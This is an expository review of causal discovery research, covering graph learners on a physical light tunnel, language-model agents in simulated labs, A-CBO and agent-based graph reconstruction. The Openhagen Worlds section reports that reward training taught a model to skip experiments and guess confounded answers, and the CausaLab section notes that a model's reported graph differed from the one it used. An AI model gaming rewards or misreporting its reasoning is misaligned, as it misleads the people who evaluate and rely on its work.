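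The error measure also has a weakness, because a false arrow can lower the error. The measure compares each gene's activity with the value the model computes from the other genes in the same cell, and effects help to predict their causes. In the A–B pair, where A causes B, the true graph has a mean absolute error of 0.80 on undisturbed samples. Adding a false arrow from B to A would reduce it to 0.68. A likelihood that includes the correction for feedback avoids this problem.

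Viñas Torné and colleagues ran a harder test on the same cells, holding out whole interventions. They kept nearly 1,000 genes and 248 interventions, and gave PACER the intervention targets. PACER had the best likelihood and the lowest mean absolute error in all three conditions, ahead of DCDFG, a relative of DCDI for large systems, and two versions of DAG-no-tears. It was also over 300 times faster than DCDFG on average. This is better evidence that a learned model can help plan experiments, but it doesn't show that the individual arrows are right, since different graphs can make similar predictions for the interventions in the test.

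### A device with known wiring

Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann built causal chambers, physical devices designed so that researchers know what influences what. One is a light tunnel in which a computer can set the brightness of a lamp's red, green and blue light. Sensors measure the light at three places and the lamp's electric current.

Xu and colleagues tested PS-MIP on ten variables from the tunnel: the three brightness settings, the current, and six readings of visible and infrared light. The true graph has 23 arrows. Each setting influences the current and all six light readings, which gives 21 physical arrows. The other two come from the control program, which makes green depend on red, and blue depend on green.

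The data consisted of 10,000 measurements from the undisturbed system and 10,000 from each of three interventions. Each intervention drew the value of one colour from a new distribution, independently of the other colours. The algorithms' input grouped the measurements by experiment and marked which group was observational, but did not identify the colour that each intervention changed.

Xu and colleagues scaled every variable to have a standard deviation of 1 in the observational data, then applied the same scaling to the interventional data. This removes the differences in variance that sorting by variance relies on, but preserves the changes that interventions cause.

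| Method | Received targets | True arrows found | Fewest false arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS-MIP | No | 23 | 4 |
| GIES | Yes | 23 | 4 |
| Algorithm of Gamella and colleagues | No | Not listed | 6 |
| UT-IGSP | No | Not listed | 7 |

PS-MIP found all 23 true arrows, in the right direction, at each of 17 penalty settings, along with 4 to 14 false ones. A user without the true graph would not know which setting was best, but the choice would only have affected the number of false arrows. PS-MIP did no worse without knowing the targets than GIES did at its best, which agrees with the theorems for systems without hidden common causes.

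The graph was good even though PS-MIP never proved that no other graph scored better. All 17 runs reached the one-hour limit, and their scores could have been 11% to 17% from the optimum.

The tunnel satisfied most of the assumptions by design. The interventions were hard, each had one target, and the computer could restore the original program afterwards. The wiring has no feedback, and Xu and colleagues checked that the other documented influences, such as the angles of the polarising filters, stayed fixed. For every true arrow, at least one intervention targeted exactly one of its ends, so in theory all the directions are identifiable.

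The false arrows probably appeared where the assumptions held only approximately. Apart from the pair of red and blue, the only pairs without a true arrow are pairs of sensor readings, so at least three of the four false connections join two readings. If a sensor's response departs slightly from PS-MIP's linear model, or the lamp flickers in a way that the settings don't reflect, two readings will remain dependent after accounting for the settings. With 40,000 measurements, even a weak dependence is easy to detect.

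This is one configuration of one device, and most of its arrows run in a simple pattern from settings to sensors. Xu and colleagues also score only the arrows, not the inferred targets or predictions of new interventions. The tunnel would be well suited to testing such predictions, because an experimenter could choose a new combination of settings, record the model's prediction and then measure the result.

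## What happens when the learner or the black box is an AI agent?

ACE, described above, trains a language model to choose interventions but supplies the correct causal graph. In other recent tests, the language model must find the graph itself. An AI agent can also be the black box, in which case an observer can change the agent's surroundings and infer from its choices what it has learned about cause and effect.

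### Experiments in a simulated laboratory

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as experimenters. Each episode draws a new random graph with three to seven variables. One variable is a crystal's resonance frequency, and the others are properties such as temperature and conductivity. Because the graph is random, prior knowledge of real crystals doesn't help the model.

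The model starts with two records of earlier crystals. It experiments on another crystal by changing one property at a time. With k variables it can make up to 4(k − 1) changes, or 12 for four variables. Finally, it states the graph and predicts the frequency of a separate crystal whose other properties it can see.

The interventions are soft, meaning that the value the model enters for a property replaces only the constant in that property's rule. The model knows which property it changed, and in the main tests the mechanisms are linear and have no noise. This makes the task much easier than the black-box task of Ke and colleagues.

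Each model made one attempt per graph, on about 50 graphs of each size. The table gives the average structural Hamming distance, followed by the share of correct predictions.

| Variables | Average arrows | GPT-5.2, high effort | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5, thinking | Qwen3.5, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.0; 100% | 0.5; 90% | 0.9; 96% | 1.1; 72% |
| 5 | 7.3 | 1.3; 92% | 3.5; 18% | 5.0; 36% | 4.8; 22% |
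| 7 | 10.3 | 4.8; 64% | 7.5; 16% | 9.1; 36% | 10.8; 22% |

GPT-5.2 recovered every three-variable graph but made nearly five errors per seven-variable graph. On the seven-variable graphs, Qwen3.5 without thinking did slightly worse than answering with a graph with no arrows would have. With thinking, Qwen3.5 predicted more frequencies correctly than GPT-5-mini did, but its graphs were worse.

The same split appears when GPT-5.2 receives different kinds of data about six-variable systems.

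| Data | Correct predictions | True arrows found | Reported arrows that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 32% | 100% |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 records and 20 interventions | 80% | 78% | 89% |

In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 used records alone to find all the arrows into the frequency, and missed only arrows among the other properties. It didn't need those to predict the frequency, because it could see the other properties directly. It had therefore learned the one mechanism it needed for prediction, although the paper concludes that predicting well is not enough to show that a model has recovered the mechanism.

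The results with interventions alone are harder to explain. On four-variable systems, GPT-5.2 predicted every frequency correctly after three interventions, but most of the arrows it reported as pointing to the frequency were wrong. Evidently, the graph a model reports is not always the one it used to make its predictions.

GPT-5-mini's most obvious fault was stopping too early. It left about half of its interventions unused in both successful and failed runs, and its final equations in failed runs typically contradicted measurements it already had. Requiring one check against those measurements raised its correct predictions on four variables from 48% to 60%. The instructions may have contributed, since they required the models to derive the equation by causal reasoning and not fit it to the data.

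The model also struggled more with arithmetic than with identifying the graph's arrows. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues made the mechanisms quadratic, GPT-5-mini's correct predictions fell from 48% to 24%, while its F1 score for arrows fell only from 0.79 to 0.74. Giving the model a well-chosen series of interventions raised correct predictions to 90%, but the F1 score still fell slightly, to 0.73. The researchers take this as evidence that a model learns more about the graph from experiments it chooses itself, but with 50 graphs, the difference is too small to settle the point.

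### A direct cause and a hidden common cause

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) describes 27 kinds of simulated problem, one of which is causal discovery with hidden common causes. In one example, the agent has to find which of humidity, pressure and turbidity directly cause growth. It receives the averages and covariances of 200 samples taken without intervention, and may make up to four hard interventions, each of which returns the averages of 20 new samples.

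The true graph is humidity → pressure → growth, with an arrow from pressure to turbidity. A hidden variable also influences both humidity and growth. A regression on the undisturbed samples would wrongly count humidity as a direct cause of growth, because humidity carries information about the hidden variable even when pressure is known.

A scripted solver, which Lorup wrote as a reference, needed three interventions.

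| Intervention | Humidity | Pressure | Turbidity | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.38 | 12.39 | 21.94 | 21.88 |
| Humidity set to 13.3 | 13.3 | 17.90 | 26.89 | 28.57 |
| Pressure set to 18.2 | 8.61 | 18.2 | 27.01 | 29.41 |
| Turbidity set to 27.8 | 8.23 | 12.05 | 27.8 | 21.29 |

Changing turbidity barely affects growth, so turbidity is not a cause. Raising pressure by 5.81 raises growth by 7.53, or about 1.30 per unit. Raising humidity by 4.92 raises growth by 6.7, but it also raises pressure by 5.51, which by itself should raise growth by about 7.1. The difference is only about 0.4. Every direct effect on growth in this problem is at least 0.6 per unit in either direction, so a direct effect of humidity would have made a difference of at least 0.6 × 4.92 = 3.0. Pressure is therefore the only direct cause.

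The table shows success rates on this family of problems. In some of them, the agent must give the size of a joint effect instead of a list of causes. A campaign is a series of linked questions about one hidden system, and the agent succeeds only if it answers all of them correctly.

| Problems | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Scripted solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63% | 40% | 96% |
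| Harder, level 1 | 96% | 38% | 100% |
| Harder, level 2 | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Harder, level 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Campaign, 3 stages | 67% | 0% | 92% |
| Campaign, 5 stages | 8% | 0% | 96% |
| Campaign, 8 or more stages | 0% | 0% | 94% |

These figures understate what Flash can do, because Lorup limited how long it could reason before each action. With a much higher limit, it succeeded on 57 of 84 harder problems and campaigns, one per family and level, up from 32. The samples for this family are also small, with only eight problems per level for Qwen on the harder problems and campaigns.

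A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved all three standard problems it tried in this family. On two sets of still longer campaigns, it solved 2 of 8 and 0 of 8, while the scripted solver solved 8 of 8 and 7 of 8. Lorup read failed long campaigns from across the families and found that the model had usually failed to write down measurements before they disappeared from view. It struggled there mainly with keeping records and planning.

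Training on these problems can also teach a model to skip the experiments. Lorup trained a nine-billion-parameter model on its own successful attempts, plus some from stronger models. Its success rate on causal problems hardly changed, going from 11% to 14%. But after training, it answered 19 of 24 questions about joint effects without any intervention, up from 5 of 23 before. An estimate from data collected without intervening sometimes falls within the permitted error by luck, so rewarding correct answers can reinforce a method that ignores confounding. Lorup recommends also checking that the model performed the relevant experiment.

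### Leaving the choice of graph to an outside procedure

The scripted solver keeps a list of the graphs that fit the evidence and chooses the experiment that best distinguishes them. Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that a language model should leave this work to an outside procedure and answer only questions about the effects of interventions.

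Their argument starts from a theorem about kernel predictors, which score an input using a fixed measure of its similarity to other inputs. Such a predictor must give nearly equal scores to nearly identical texts. The difference between two scores is at most

B × κ × √(2δ)

where δ measures how dissimilar the texts are, B limits the predictor's weights, and κ limits the size of its representations. In a written description of a system with d variables, Roy and Parbhoo estimate that the decisive difference between two candidate answers shrinks in proportion to 1/d². The largest possible difference in score then shrinks as 1/d, so with 24 variables it is a quarter of what it is with six.

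The paper applies this result to fine-tuning, preference training and learning from examples in a prompt. For fine-tuning, the result holds only while training leaves the model's measure of similarity almost unchanged, and the paper acknowledges that a model could avoid this limit by learning new representations. A small difference in score can also be enough to choose correctly, so the theorem doesn't prove that language models cannot do causal discovery.

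Their alternative, A-CBO, works as follows:

1. The language model proposes eight candidate graphs, which start with equal probabilities.
2. An outside program finds the most informative question of the form "Does C change if someone intervenes on A?"
3. The language model answers three times, and the program takes the majority answer.
4. The program multiplies the probability of each graph that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and of each graph that disagrees by 0.1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
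5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until one graph has a probability above 0.99, or for 20 rounds.

Suppose the only candidates are the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C. Intervening on A changes C only in the chain. One "yes" to whether C changed raises the probability of the chain from 0.5 to 0.9, a second raises it to 0.988, and a third to 0.999.

The guarantee for A-CBO assumes that the true graph is among the candidates, that some intervention distinguishes it from each of the others, and that the model's answers are right more than half the time. The last assumption is the weakest, because nobody performs the interventions. The model answers from a text that lists correlations and independences, which are the same for the chain and the fork, so it can only guess whether intervening on A would change C. If it repeats the same guess three times, the program assigns almost all the probability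 to an unsupported answer.

Roy and Parbhoo use this pair as an example and mistakenly state that the two graphs are not Markov equivalent. A-CBO may help a model work out what a list of independences implies, but it cannot replace the experiments needed to choose between graphs in the same equivalence class.

The stated number of rounds is also too low. With eight candidates and a 1% error rate, the theorem guarantees at least a 92% probability of finding the right graph after one round. But one yes-or-no answer can't identify which of eight graphs is right, and even with perfect answers it would generally take three rounds. The proof assumes that every question separates the true graph from all its rivals at once.

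The experimental evidence is stronger for small systems than for large ones. In the Corr2Cause benchmark, a model reads a list of correlations and independences among two to six variables and judges whether a causal claim follows. A-CBO raised GLM-5.1's F1 score from 34.2 to 93.2, slightly above the 92.0 of a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned for the task. For LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning, the score rose from 26.8 to 72.6. These gains may come partly from asking many small questions instead of one large one. Roy and Parbhoo cite earlier work in which reasoning models did well by following the PC algorithm within a single prompt, with no outside procedure.

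On systems with 7 to 24 variables, A-CBO with GLM-5.1 scored 83% or 86%, depending on the table, while a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 52%. But the correct answer to every question in this test is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%, and the test doesn't measure whether A-CBO recognises a true causal claim in a large system.

### Reading a causal graph from an agent's choices

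When the black box is an AI agent, its choices can reveal causal structure even if it never states a graph. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned the causal structure relevant to its goal if it makes the best choice under a large enough range of interventions. Their proof shows how an observer could reconstruct that structure from the agent's choices alone.

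The interventions in the theorem are local, so they change a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable. They can fix a value, shift it or reverse it. The observer can also mix interventions by applying one with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. As q changes, the agent's best choice flips at some point, and the value of q at that point reveals a probability.

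The switch and the unreliable lamp from earlier are a simple example. The lamp is lit with probability 3/4 when the switch is on and 1/4 when it is off. An agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise. It can't see the switch or the lamp, but it knows which mixture applies.

In the first mixture, someone turns the switch on with probability q and otherwise forces the lamp off. The lamp is lit with probability 3q/4, so the agent should change its guess from "off" to "lit" when q passes 2/3. An observer who doesn't know how the lamp works can use this threshold to find p, the probability that the lamp lights when the switch is on. At the threshold, q × p = 1/2, so p = 1/(2 × 2/3) = 3/4.

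In the second mixture, someone turns the switch off with probability q and otherwise forces the lamp to be lit. The guess flips at q = 2/3 again, which now gives p = 1/4. Turning the switch on or off therefore affects the lamp. If the lamp controlled the switch instead, undisturbed samples could look the same, but the lamp would be lit half the time whatever anyone did to the switch, so neither guess would flip before q reached 1.

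The general proof uses many such flips to recover the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's reward, directly or indirectly. It can't recover variables that don't influence the reward. If the lamp controlled the switch, for example, the agent could guess perfectly well without knowing that the switch existed.

### What the theorem assumes

The exact result requires the agent to make the best possible choice under every mixture of local interventions. A second theorem allows a small regret, the expected reward the agent loses by not making the best choice. The recovered probabilities are then approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret when it is small, and the recovered graph may be missing weak arrows.

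In the lamp example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 could change its first guess anywhere between q = 0.63 and q = 0.70. The observer would then estimate the probability to be between 0.71 and 0.79, when it is actually 3/4.

The theorems also require that:

- the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its reward;
- some change in the environment would change the best decision;
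- the observer knows how the reward depends on the decision and the environment;
- the interventions cover all the common causes, even if the agent can't see them.

The first condition excludes most robots and software agents, whose actions change the situations they face next. The theorems hold for almost all environments, except where a variable affects only something irrelevant to the average reward. For example, if X changes the spread of Y but not its mean, and the reward is the sum of Y and the decision, the agent's choices can't reveal X.

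Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction in 1,000 random simulated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. The recovered graphs and probabilities became less accurate as the allowed regret increased. The experiment involved no language model, so it is more a test of the mathematics than evidence about present-day AI systems.

The theorem proves that an agent's choices, taken together, contain enough information to reconstruct the graph. Its implications for the agent's inner workings are open to dispute. A huge lookup table with the best choice for every mixture would also meet the theorem's conditions, but nothing in it would look like a graph. To claim that an agent reasons with a causal model, we would also need evidence from inside the agent.

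The theorem also helps explain why GPT-5.2 could predict crystal frequencies without finding most of the graph. The interventions that Richens and Everitt require an agent to handle include hiding some of its inputs. *CausaLab* instead gives the model all the other properties of the final crystal, so it needs only one equation to predict the frequency. If the test hid some of those properties, the model would have to infer them from the rest, which requires more of the graph.

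### Learning from records of past actions

If an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt well, it has to get that knowledge from training. Song and Cai (2027) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that records of past actions may not be enough to learn it from when a hidden variable influenced both the actions and their outcomes.

Suppose a hidden variable U has variance 1. In the records, action A equals U plus noise of variance 1, and outcome Y equals U plus independent noise. A has no effect on Y, but the best prediction of Y from the records is A/2. An agent that relies on this prediction and sets A to 2 will expect Y to average 1, but Y will average 0. More records would make the agent more confident in the wrong prediction. The problem doesn't arise if the recorded actions depended only on variables that the agent's model takes as input.

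Song and Cai's method, Causal Compose, is for agents that work with several connected services, such as payment and delivery. It treats the agent's own actions as interventions, looks for changes in one service that follow actions in another, and keeps an arrow between the two once it has verified at least one such response. If each trial has a 1/2 chance of including the action and a 1/2 chance of detecting the response, 22 trials per arrow are enough to find every one of ten true arrows with 95% probability.

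This guarantee does not cover false arrows. A single match is enough to keep an arrow, so running more trials also makes it more likely that a coincidence will keep a false one. Before relying on the graph to plan, the agent would need a stricter rule, such as comparing how often the response occurs with and without the action.
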